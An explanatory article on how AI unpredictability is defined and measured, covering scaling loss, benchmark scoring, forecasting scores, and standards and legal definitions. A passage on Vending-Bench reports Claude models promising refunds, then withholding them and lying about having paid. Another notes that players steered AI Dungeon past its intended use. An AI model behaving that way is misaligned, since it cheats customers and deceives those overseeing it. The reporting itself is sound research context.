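# What "Unpredictable" Means for AI Capabilities, and How Predictability Is Measured

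## Four questions behind the word "unpredictable"

Writers on artificial intelligence call a system unpredictable when it is hard to know beforehand what it will be able to do, or what it will actually do. The word is common in safety research and in the press, and standards bodies and legislators have their own definitions of several related terms. Unpredictability matters because people who cannot foresee a system's behaviour have little basis for deciding how closely to supervise it or whether to release it. Much of the disagreement about how unpredictable AI is arises because people use the word for several different things, and a system can be very hard to forecast in one respect but easy to forecast in another.

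An AI agent that handles refund requests is enough to show the difference. Such agents are already on the market: PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) covers Amazon's launch of some at the start of December 2026. A shop that is thinking of using one might ask:

- What will a larger model be able to do, before anyone trains it?
- On which requests will this agent fail?
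- Will the same request end the same way twice?
- How often will a known misbehaviour occur in use, and will a new kind appear?

These questions concern different outcomes, and evidence that settles one of them often has no bearing on the rest.

### Inside the refund agent

The agent is built around a language model, a large neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). On its own, a model only produces text. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools, which are software functions it can call, and lets it work in a loop where it reads the customer's message, looks up the order, replies, and changes the order.

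*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of agents like this. The agent gets a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database of orders. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more, and she wants to know both amounts. The policy allows one return or one exchange per delivered order, so the agent should return the bottle, which saves her more, and state both amounts somewhere in its replies.

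τ-bench is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. One complete attempt at one task is a run. A run succeeds if the database ends in the single correct state and the replies contain the required information.

That rule is quick and objective, but it misses some failures. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could break the policy by issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm, and still pass. *τ-bench* also includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) points out that an agent that does nothing will pass these tasks, because the correct final database is the unchanged one. A do-nothing agent scored 38% on the airline tasks. To forecast whether an agent will succeed, a forecaster therefore has to know whether success means passing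 the benchmark or treating the customer as the policy requires.

### What a larger model will be able to do

Developers first pretrain a model by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers inside the network, until it predicts a huge body of text well. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. To calculate it, the evaluator takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, then averages these values over the text. A lower loss means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.91 means that the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens was about 40%.

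Loss is the part of AI development that people forecast best. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that loss fell smoothly as developers added computing power, data and parameters over several orders of magnitude, but that particular abilities did not improve as smoothly. Versions of the language model GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion version got 8% right, and the 175-billion version 80%. The paper compares this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than a given day. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model can produce, so performance on it can change quickly while the average changes slowly. Researchers have since disputed how sudden the jump in addition was, and what "emergent", the usual word for such jumps,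 should mean.

The same paper is also one source of the confusion. Its abstract attributes "unpredictable specific capabilities, inputs, and outputs" to large models, using one adjective for at least three things. Unpredictable capabilities are abilities that appear with scale and that people did not foresee before the model was built. The paper uses unpredictable inputs to mean that an existing model may have abilities that go unnoticed until somebody happens to type the right request. Unpredictable outputs are the varied answers that a model gives even to the same request.

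The contrast between loss and abilities has held up well four years on. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Measured on OpenAI's internal code, loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. At about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that such abilities would appear at those levels. He expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

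Loss is also a limited guide because it leaves out everything developers do after pretraining. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. He credits nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time to training after pretraining and to models that reason at length before answering. Broad trends can also change pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked at four overall measures of ability, and three sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. A shop that knew the next model's loss to two decimal places would still not know whether that model could split a refund across two payment cards.

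### Where an agent fails, and whether it fails there again

Once the agent exists, the shop can test it and measure its average, say 70% of requests handled correctly. But the shop can't tell from the average which requests will fail. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems that each have an average performance of 62.5%. For one system, how winding the road is is enough to predict how a trip will go, and for another, fog is enough. Two of the six have failures so scattered that predicting them would take a complicated formula, if any formula would work. A passenger who can check the road and the weather therefore has good reason not to treat the six as equals.

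A separate question is whether an agent will respond the same way to the same request twice. It may not, because the model produces probabilities and the software around it draws each token at random in proportion to them, so two runs can differ from any word onward. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. The software divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities. If "approve" scores one point higher than "decline" and there are no other candidates, the software picks "approve" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the highest-scoring token.

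Runs can differ even at a temperature of zero. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task, including *τ-bench* tasks with refunds, and set the temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it. Every model still often failed on a repeat of a task that it had already solved. Part of the cause is that computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of the operations, which can change with how many other requests the server is handling at the time. A difference in the last decimal place can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and the conversations diverge from there. In *τ-bench*, the simulated customer's wording also varies between runs, as a real customer's would.

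Average performance can be stable even when individual outcomes are unpredictable. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) reports an experiment in which complaint-handling agents ran each of 100 scenarios five times, and their overall scores stayed steady from one round to the next. A shop could predict next month's failure rate quite well without knowing whether an agent will resolve a particular customer's complaint.

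### Able to, and inclined to

In the questions so far, the agent has been trying to do its job. The question about misbehaviour requires distinguishing capability from propensity. Capability is what a system can do when well prompted and equipped. Propensity is how often it does something in ordinary use, regardless of what it is able to do.

Refunds provide an example of each. When Rabanser and colleagues checked the *τ-bench* conversations for broken rules, wrong charges and wrong refunds were the most common violation for all models. They attributed this to the difficulty of exact calculation, which makes it a capability problem. In Vending-Bench, a simulation by Andon Labs in which models run a vending-machine business, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 was able to pay refunds. But TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that it agreed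 to refund a customer for an expired chocolate bar and then never paid, reasoning that "every dollar matters".

Propensities of this sort are hard to forecast because they come and go between versions. Andon Labs's *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 and two later models lied about paying refunds, but that Opus 4.8 did not. Opus 5 then earned a record balance in the simulation while ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. All of these models were instructed to make money, so the results are a poor guide to how often an agent instructed to follow a refund policy would behave this way. They do suggest that a clean record for one version is weak evidence about the next.

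New kinds of misbehaviour are harder to predict because nobody has a test for them. The developers of the video game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but Ganguli and colleagues describe how players found inputs that got it to discuss any subject. The adapted model still had GPT-3's general abilities, just as a refund agent built on a general model would. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, adds in an explainer on emergent abilities that tests can generally show that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one. Simple tricks that people discover after training, such as asking a model to think step by step, can make it much better at mathematics, and an early test with a plain prompt would have missed that improvement.

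### A coin that lands heads 70% of the time

Measuring how predictable any of these outcomes is requires a way to score forecasts. Yes-or-no outcomes are usually scored with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers "50%" scores 0.25.

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and the forecaster knows it. The forecast is 0.7 on every toss. Heads costs (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 and tails costs (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49, so the average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Nobody who knows only the coin's bias can do better in the long run. If the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is

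p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

and the forecaster controls only q. Certainty of heads (q = 1) costs 0.30 on average. Because the best q is always p, stating one's true belief gives the best expected score, which is what makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

A forecaster who does not know the coin's bias could toss it n times and forecast the observed share of heads. The expected squared difference between that share and the true bias is 0.21/n, so the expected score is 0.21 + 0.21/n, which is 0.231 after ten tosses and 0.2102 after a thousand. The constant 0.21 reflects aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance, while the 0.21/n that shrinks with more tosses reflects epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) divides the squared error of a coin forecast in the same way.

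*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes that the line between chance and ignorance is clear only within a chosen model of the situation. For example, someone who knew the full physical state of the coin during each toss could beat 0.21. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) shows that even accepted definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict one another. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, and a forecaster cannot tell which. The forecaster's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it is defined as the disagreement among the remaining possibilities, but close to zero if it is defined as the number of possibilities left.

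The rough division is still very useful for the refund agent. Suppose one agent handles every ordinary request correctly but fails on every request with two payment cards, which make up 30% of the total. Another has a 70% chance of success on any request. A forecaster who knows only the success rate scores 0.21 on both. A forecaster who also knows the pattern and checks the payment method scores a perfect 0 on the first agent, but still 0.21 on the second. Rabanser and colleagues similarly object that accuracy is the same for an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks and one that fails equally often at random.

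The shop's questions can also be asked about just the agent that has trouble with two cards. The same request always ends the same way, and anyone who has studied the agent's record can name the requests it will get wrong. Yet its developer may have had no idea before training that the model would be able to handle refunds. The record could also miss a rarer fault. If each conversation has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance that the agent will promise a refund and then withhold it, there is a 37% chance that the fault won't appear in 1,000 test conversations.

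## How standards, laws and risk analysts define the terms

Suppose the shop buys an agent that refuses every refund, including the ones its policy requires. The agent is consistent, because repeating a request gets the same answer, and predictable, because anyone who has watched it for an afternoon can forecast that answer. But it is not reliable. The example is a useful test for official definitions, because a definition that treats these properties as the same will either approve the agent or fault it for the wrong reason.

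### Predictability and reliability in the standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define basic AI terms in a joint technical standard, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), usually known by its number, 22989. It defines predictability as the property of an AI system that lets customers, staff and other stakeholders make reliable assumptions about its output. In a separate clause, it defines reliability as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results".

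The wording on reliability comes from information security. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020) had already used it, crediting a 2018 security standard. Reliable behaviour must be both consistent and what somebody intended. An agent that pays a valid refund on Monday and refuses an identical one on Tuesday is unreliable because it is inconsistent. An agent that always refuses is consistent but still unreliable, because the shop intended it to pay valid refunds. It is predictable, though, because the definition of predictability doesn't mention intentions. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) makes the same distinction, because it defines reliability by whether a system fails, and a failure can be predictable.

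In its 2020 report, ISO/IEC defines "consistency" as uniformity and freedom from contradiction among the documents or parts of a system. This is different from two runs of the same request ending the same way.

The 2020 report, which the Bureau of Indian Standards has reissued as an Indian standard, also has a passage on unpredictability, which defines predictability as a person's ability to work out what an AI system will do next in a particular setting, whether or not the person can explain why. In its traffic example, human drivers quickly and almost unconsciously guess what other cars will do, based on long experience, so a self-driving car that behaves slightly differently can end up in a collision. By this definition, a system is unpredictable if it surprises a person in a familiar situation, even if it made no mistake. The car, for example, might have obeyed every traffic rule.

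Neither document sets a scale for predictability or specifies whose assumptions count when an engineer can foresee a refusal but a first-time customer can't. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines predictability more broadly, as the extent to which people can anticipate indicators such as performance and safety. This definition covers anything from a single query to the direction of the whole field. A formal measure has to specify who or what is making the prediction and what information they have.

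The 2020 report adds that a system that keeps learning in use may become harder to predict, because the basis of its decisions can change. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) argues that unpredictability is also intrinsic to "frozen" systems, which have stopped learning.

Some official definitions combine surprise with other properties. CERT/CC's *Predictability and Influence*, part of a risk-scoring framework from a computer-security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, uses one scale for both how well people can anticipate a system and its potential to mislead them. An agent that always promises a refund and never pays would be easy to anticipate but would mislead every customer. A glossary on the Oregon Legislature's website includes a definition of "anomaly" that covers deviations from a specification and deviations from "someone's perceptions or experiences". Under that definition,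 a correct refund is an anomaly if a manager expected the agent to refuse it, and so is a refund that the agent wrongly withholds.

### A time limit and a setting

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which takes its definition of reliability from another ISO/IEC document, TS 5723. As *Update Opacity* (2026) quotes it, reliability is the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", for a given time and under given conditions. This is more exact than the definition in 22989, but whether a system counts as reliable depends on the time and conditions, which someone has to specify. For example, an agent that works for 40 days and then stops handling gift cards after a software update has failed over the first 60 days but not over the first 30. If the stated conditions exclude gift cards, it hasn't failed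 over either period.

Those conditions also connect reliability to robustness, which is roughly the ability to keep performing when circumstances change. ISO and IEC have not settled how the two relate. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) finds that the 2020 report and a draft of 22989 make reliability a part of robustness, while a draft of 25059, the standard on AI quality, does the reverse. A buyer who asks only for a "reliability" figure may therefore not learn that an agent handles tidy requests well but fails on misspelt ones.

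ISO and IEC are now drafting a statistical method for assessing reliability. DIN's *Information Technology*, a project entry from the German standards institute, gives its planned number as TS 25570, its start as February 2025 and its status as a working draft. The approach is visible in ISO/IEC's *Information Technology* (2024), a working-group outline with the same full title. An analyst collects a log of failures, fits a statistical model of how they arrive, and estimates the probability that the system will run for a stated period without one. In the simplest case, failures arrive independently at a constant rate λ, and the probability of getting through a period t without a failure is

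R(t) = e^(−λt)

Most of the models in the outline let the rate change over time, as it should if developers are repairing faults.

One of the outline's examples is a rule engine inside a banking product. It had passed extensive testing, but its measured probability of running for an hour without failure was 10⁻⁸. The team then set a target of an 85% chance of running for a full day without failure, and found 45 more potential failures to fix. If failures occur at a constant rate, the first figure means one about every three minutes, and the target means one about every six days. The first rate is hard to believe for a product that had passed extensive testing, so the 10⁻⁸ may be a mistake.

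The outline also draws on a study of self-driving test cars by Jie Min and colleagues. The study counted a disengagement as a failure, meaning that the car gave a warning or the test driver had to take over. A nervous driver will record more disengagements than a relaxed one in the same car. No single curve fitted every company's records. One suited Waymo and Cruise, a second suited Pony AI and a third suited Zoox.

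For a refund agent, the number of requests matters more than the number of hours. If an agent has an independent 99% chance of handling each request correctly and receives 200 requests in a day, it has about a 13% chance of finishing the day without a failure.

The hard part is deciding what to record in the failure log. In one of the outline's sample cases, a scheduling agent proposes overlapping meetings, and ISO/IEC counts this as a reliability failure because nobody intended the behaviour. In another, a company's software uses a language model through a commercial service that always supplies the latest version. Newer versions are more accurate on the subject, but some no longer produce output in the form the software needs, which is also a reliability failure of the company's system.

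Yet the same outline excludes whether an output is factually correct, fair or safe. That exclusion seems hard to maintain, because a meeting with the wrong people is both an incorrect output and a failure. In practice, the operator decides what counts as a failure by choosing what to log. An agent that refuses every refund will have no recorded failures if the shop logs only crashes and garbled replies, but it will fail on the first valid request if the shop also logs wrongful refusals.

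The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses "reliability" in a wider sense. Its "reliability challenges" include fabricated information, flawed code and misleading advice. A false claim stated confidently in a well-formed reply is therefore a reliability problem under that report's usage, but an assessment based on the ISO/IEC outline could miss it.

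Official documents also use "emerge" in different senses. In its playbook on measuring AI risk, NIST writes that risks can emerge from technical features combined with social ones, such as who operates a system and in what setting. Such risks can be predictable. If a shop installs an overcautious refund agent and closes its complaints desk in the same week, the combination leaves customers who are wrongly denied refunds with nowhere to complain, which most people could predict.

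### What a diligent developer would have foreseen

In law, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonably careful party in the developer's position could have anticipated it, whether or not the developer did. The 1932 American appeals court case of the tug *T. J. Hooper* shows how the test works. Two barges under tow sank in a gale off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held these owners liable, because the crews could have anticipated the storm with a cheap receiver.

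The European Union's AI Act applies a similar idea before any harm occurs. The provider of a "high-risk" system must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using it as intended. The provider must also evaluate the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The definition is partly circular because it repeats "reasonably foreseeable", but it makes clear that a provider can't disclaim a use by leaving it out of the manual. A provider that never considered an obvious misuse has broken the rule even if no customer ever tries it.

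These duties do not apply yet. An amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and the later one to AI inside products already covered by EU safety law. An ordinary refund agent would probably be outside both groups, but an agent that decides which customers may buy on credit would be in the first.

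California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model (one trained with an exceptionally large amount of computing power) will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a kind listed in the law, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing these risks. A developer breaks the law if it ignores its framework or makes false statements about the risk, but not merely by failing to predict a catastrophe.

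SB 53 does not define "foreseeable", so courts would have to rely on ordinary ideas of reasonable care, which set no minimum probability. A fault that occurs in one conversation in 1,000 can be foreseeable even if nobody can predict which conversation it will occur in. What a careful party could anticipate also changes as knowledge spreads. The developers of AI Dungeon may have had little warning in 2020 that players would steer a fantasy game onto any subject they liked. A shop that uses a general-purpose model to handle refunds today would find it much harder to claim that it did not expect customers to do the same.

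### Risk with and without surprise

Risk analysts need a vocabulary for things that may never happen. In *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, who worked on the safety of nuclear plants, reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The answer is a list of triplets,

R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}

where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it would do. They objected to the common shortcut of multiplying probability by damage. Suppose a refund agent wrongly denies a $50 refund in one conversation out of 50, and has a one-in-a-million chance per conversation of leaking customer records at a cost of $1 million. Each scenario has an expected cost of $1 per conversation. The shop can budget for the first, while the second could close it.

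Kaplan and Garrick also addressed the objection that any such list is incomplete, and that the scenarios to worry about are the ones nobody thought of. They added a category for all other scenarios and gave it a probability too, using whatever evidence there is, including how long similar systems have run without an unlisted accident. This is a sensible way to account for unlisted scenarios, but it works less well for a new kind of AI model, because there is no long record of similar systems.

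The 2020 ISO/IEC report uses a broader definition of risk, "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where an effect is any deviation from the expected, good or bad. Once the shop knows that the agent refuses everything, very little is uncertain, so there is hardly any risk in this sense, although the harm to customers is certain. The wrongful refusal is still on Kaplan and Garrick's list, with a probability of 1.

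The essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb popularized "black swan" as a name for an extreme event that nobody expected. *On the Meaning of a Black Swan in a Risk Context* (2013), by the risk researcher Terje Aven, defines it more precisely as a surprising extreme event relative to present knowledge or beliefs. The glossary of the Society for Risk Analysis, a professional body, also defines the surprise relative to somebody's knowledge. The same event can therefore be a black swan for one party and routine for another. If a model provider changes its model without notice and a shop's AI agent pays out a year's profits overnight, the shop's owner will be astonished, but the provider's engineers may have known about the change for weeks.

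Aven distinguishes events that nobody knew were possible, events that others knew about but the analysts did not, and events that the analysts listed but dismissed as too unlikely to matter. All three can be black swans, because the term describes what someone believed. In law, though, only the first kind gives a developer a strong claim that the harm was unforeseeable. If others knew about the event, a careful developer could have asked them, and if the developer listed the event and dismissed it, the developer had foreseen it.

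### The agent that refuses every refund

The definitions give the agent quite different verdicts:

| Definition | What would violate it or meet it | The agent that refuses every refund |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability in ISO/IEC 22989 | Violation: stakeholders can't form dependable expectations of the output | No violation, once they know its habit |
| Reliability in ISO/IEC 22989 | Violation: behaviour is inconsistent, or is not what somebody intended | Violation, because the shop intended it to pay valid claims |
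| Reliability in NIST's framework | Violation: a failure to perform as required within the stated time and conditions | Violation at the first valid claim |
| Foreseeable risk in the EU AI Act | Violation: the provider of a high-risk system overlooks a risk that a careful provider would find | Foreseeable after one test, but probably outside the high-risk rules |
| Catastrophic risk in SB 53 | Met by a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or vast damage | Not met, because the harm is far too small |
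| Aven's black swan | Met by an extreme event that surprises someone, given what they know | Not met |

Whether a system is reliable depends on whose intentions count. If the owner had privately wanted an agent that never pays, "consistent intended behaviour" would describe it, and the customers' complaints would be about the owner. A written behavioural specification, which states what the system should and should not do, at least records the intention.

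Whether the agent is predictable depends on the outcome being forecast. Anyone who knows the agent's habit can forecast that it will refuse a refund. Forecasting whether the refusal will be correct also requires knowing whether the customer is entitled to the refund, much as predicting when the other agent would fail on two payment cards required checking the payment method.

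## Predictability depends on who is predicting

The ISO/IEC definitions of predictability do not specify whose forecasts count. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* proposes a measure that depends explicitly on the predictor and its resources. It defines unpredictability as the lowest expected score that any predictor in a chosen family can reach under a proper scoring rule.

### The definition

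For a system that treats every request separately, the formula is

Q(p, ℰ, ℱ_b) = min over p̂ in ℱ_b of 𝔼[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

From the inside out, the symbols mean:

- i is an instance, such as one refund request, s is the system, and u is the user.
- V is the outcome of interest, which the paper calls validity. It could be safety, cost or response time, but here it is success. On any one occasion it has a value v, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
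- p is the true probability of success for a given request, system and user, and p̂ is a predictor's estimate of it.
- S is the scoring rule, for example the Brier score, where lower is better.
- 𝔼 is the expected value, an average over the possible outcomes and over the usual mix of requests, systems and users, which the paper writes as ℰ.
- ℱ_b is the family of predictors, and b is their budget, a limit on data, computing power, number of inputs or some other resource.

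If the shop has one agent and is interested only in one customer, Alice, Q measures how hard it is to forecast whether the agent will handle her requests correctly. The paper also has a longer formula for systems that remember or change. There, the predictor sees the whole history of requests, outputs and results, and forecasts an outcome a stated time ahead.

Because Q is a minimum, testing a few predictors can only show that Q is no higher than their lowest score. An untested predictor may still do well even if all the tested ones do badly.

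The budget matters because the measure would be nearly useless without it. Suppose the family contained every rule that a computer can follow, and the system always responded to the same request in the same way. Q would be zero, because one of those rules runs an exact copy of the system and checks the result. A shop would gain little from that forecast, since making it takes as much work as doing the job.

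### Six cars that each complete 62.5% of their trips

The paper applies the measure to six imaginary self-driving cars, labelled A to F. It draws each car's record as a grid, with how winding the road is along one side and how thick the fog is along the other. A smaller grid with invented entries is enough to show the calculation. Suppose it has four levels of each condition, and all 16 combinations are equally common.

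Only bends affect Car A. It completes every trip on the two gentlest levels, half its trips on the third and none on the sharpest. Fog affects Car B in the same way, and bends have no effect on it. Car C succeeds whenever the bend and fog levels add to five or less, which covers 10 of the 16 combinations. Car D also depends on both, so it needs no separate treatment.

The paper leaves open whether cars E and F have any pattern. Suppose that only E does. Car E always succeeds in 10 particular combinations of conditions, scattered around the grid (three in each outer row and column, two in each inner one). Car F has a 62.5% chance of success on every trip, whatever the conditions.

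These are the best Brier scores that a predictor could reach with different information:

| Car | Knows only the average | Knows the bends | Knows the fog | Knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.234 | 0.063 | 0.234 | 0.063 |
| B | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| C | 0.234 | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0 |
| E | 0.234 | 0.219 | 0.219 | 0 |
| F | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.234 |

Car C's success rates are 100%, 75%, 50% and 25%, from the gentlest level of bend to the sharpest. If a predictor is given only the bends and forecasts the success rate p at each level, its expected score is p(1 − p), which gives 0, 0.1875, 0.25 and 0.1875. The average is 0.156.

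The most predictable car is A for someone with a map and B for someone with a weather report. For someone with both, C and E are tied. Someone who knows only the average can't tell any of the cars apart.

The tie between cars C and E depends on how many test drives the predictor can use. One short rule covers car C, but a predictor can get a perfect score on car E only by learning the result for every combination separately. The logistic functions the paper considers, which are smooth S-shaped curves, would miss most of E's pattern. Learning 16 results is easy, but 20 conditions at four levels each would give more than a trillion combinations, too many to cover with test drives. Car E would then be as unpredictable in practice as car F, even though nothing about E is random.

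### The validity envelope

A passenger may not need a forecast for every trip, as long as some trips can be relied on to succeed. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls the conditions for such trips the validity envelope. Formally, it is the largest part of the distribution ℰ in which expected success is at least ω and the predictor's expected score is at most σ. The user chooses both limits.

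Suppose a car's owner requires 95% success and a Brier score of at most 0.05. If the owner has car C and knows both conditions, the envelope is the 10 combinations in which the car always succeeds. Adding an eleventh would lower the success rate to 91%. Without the weather report, the envelope shrinks to the gentlest roads, a quarter of all trips, because including the next level of bends would lower the success rate to 87.5%. Car A's envelope is half of all trips, and car F has no envelope.

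The limit on the score is necessary because the paper calculates expected success from the predictor's own probabilities. A predictor that gave every trip a 100% chance of success would meet the 95% requirement everywhere. But its average score on car F would be 0.375, far above the limit of 0.05.

Both requirements apply to averages, which is a weakness. If 1% of the trips inside an otherwise perfect envelope lead to a village whose bridge has collapsed, the success rate is still 99%, even though the envelope includes a trip that always fails. An owner who cares about the worst trip has to set limits for each kind of trip separately.

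### Predictable failure

A car that never completes a trip has an unpredictability of zero, the same as a car that always does, so a buyer who looked only at Q might choose the car that always fails. The paper acknowledges this and recommends weighing predictability against performance.

The paper also warns that a simple system is not necessarily predictable in the relevant sense. Suppose a program sorts photographs into cats and dogs by always answering "cat". As with the agent that refuses every refund, forecasting which of its answers will be wrong requires doing the program's job, which is to tell the cats from the dogs.

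Choosing between two systems can be difficult when one is more accurate and the other more predictable. In the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which software agents attempt tasks modelled on animal intelligence tests, the entry Sparklemotion was more accurate than Juohmaru but much less predictable. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for predictors of language models' success, illustrates the same problem with two imaginary systems. One answers 66% of questions correctly, and its predictor has a Brier score of 0.132. The other answers 50% correctly, but its predictor has a better score of 0.029. The less accurate system may be the better choice if a person can take over whenever the predictor expects a failure, but otherwise the more accurate one is better.

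One way to combine the two is to reject the requests that the predictor expects the model to fail, and measure accuracy on the rest. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reports a case in which versions of GPT-3 had to tidy up data, such as dates in inconsistent formats. A separate predictor estimated the chance of success on each item, and the researchers rejected those below 1%. This removed 46% of the failures and only 1.5% of the correct answers, raising accuracy from 55.2% to 69.2% on the remaining items. A higher threshold would remove more failures but also more correct answers. Plotting accuracy against the share of rejected requests gives an accuracy-rejection curve, which an organization can use to estimate how much work it would have to hand to people to reach a given accuracy.

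### Whether a system can be unpredictable in itself

The formula needs a family of predictors, so "this system is unpredictable" seems to be an incomplete statement, like "this town is far away". Car B is unpredictable to a person with a map but quite predictable to a person with a weather report.

However, chance sets a limit for every predictor. Enlarging the family of predictors can lower Q or leave it unchanged, but under the Brier score Q can never fall below the average of p(1 − p). For car F that minimum is 0.234, whatever maps, weather reports or computing power a predictor has, just as it was 0.21 for the coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The minimum depends on the system and the conditions in which it operates, not on the predictor's skill, so calling car F unpredictable without naming a predictor is reasonable.

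This reply is right but limited, because p depends on which facts the description of the situation includes, as it did with the coin. A language model's software draws tokens using a sequence of numbers that another program generates, and someone who had that sequence could forecast the draws. The minimum is therefore the same for every predictor with the same information. The minimum that matters for a shop is the one for information it could realistically have before the agent starts work.

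It is also hard in practice to know when a predictor has reached the minimum. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that errors that look random can turn out to come from the predictor's ignorance once someone finds a pattern. If the best available predictor scores 0.2 on an agent, the agent may be like car F or car E. Repeating each request many times would help show which, because a request that always ends the same way adds nothing to the minimum.

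Most evidence on predictability therefore shows how well particular predictors have done. The predictor can be a person, a separate statistical model or the AI system itself.

### People

People can often tell which tasks are difficult, and their judgments help predict where language models will fail. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023 on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting data. Each task's difficulty score, from 0 to 100, was the percentage of people that volunteers would expect to fail it. The models' accuracy generally fell as difficulty rose.

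But the models still made errors on easy tasks. A model that could add 50-digit numbers might fail on "Add 3913 and 92", then succeed when the user typed "3913 + 92 =". No model in Meta's LLaMA family reached 60% accuracy on the easiest tasks. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on tasks of medium and high difficulty. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. At a strict limit, a validity envelope based on difficulty alone would have contained almost no tasks.

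Zhou and colleagues also showed people the models' finished answers and asked whether they were correct, which should be easier than forecasting. Participants still accepted many wrong answers. The only exceptions were easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where checking takes little effort and participants rarely made this mistake. They could recognize that a question was hard, but they were not suspicious enough of the answers. Most participants were not experts, so a specialist checking answers in their own field might do better.

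People also form expectations from a model's previous answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of this, using questions from 79 tasks. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no revision, so they trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would lead people to revise. BERT's predictions suggest that people revise more often after seeing a mistake than after a correct answer.

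People often revise their expectations of a language model in ways that would make sense for a human but not for the model. Participants who saw Llama 2 correctly track which positions players held in a football match became more confident that it could answer a second question of the same kind. It got that question wrong, although the wording was almost identical to the first.

This can make a more capable model worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem may reasonably trust it with all three subjects, and if the user asks about each equally often, a third of its answers will be wrong. The user of the first model sticks to arithmetic and gets no wrong answers.

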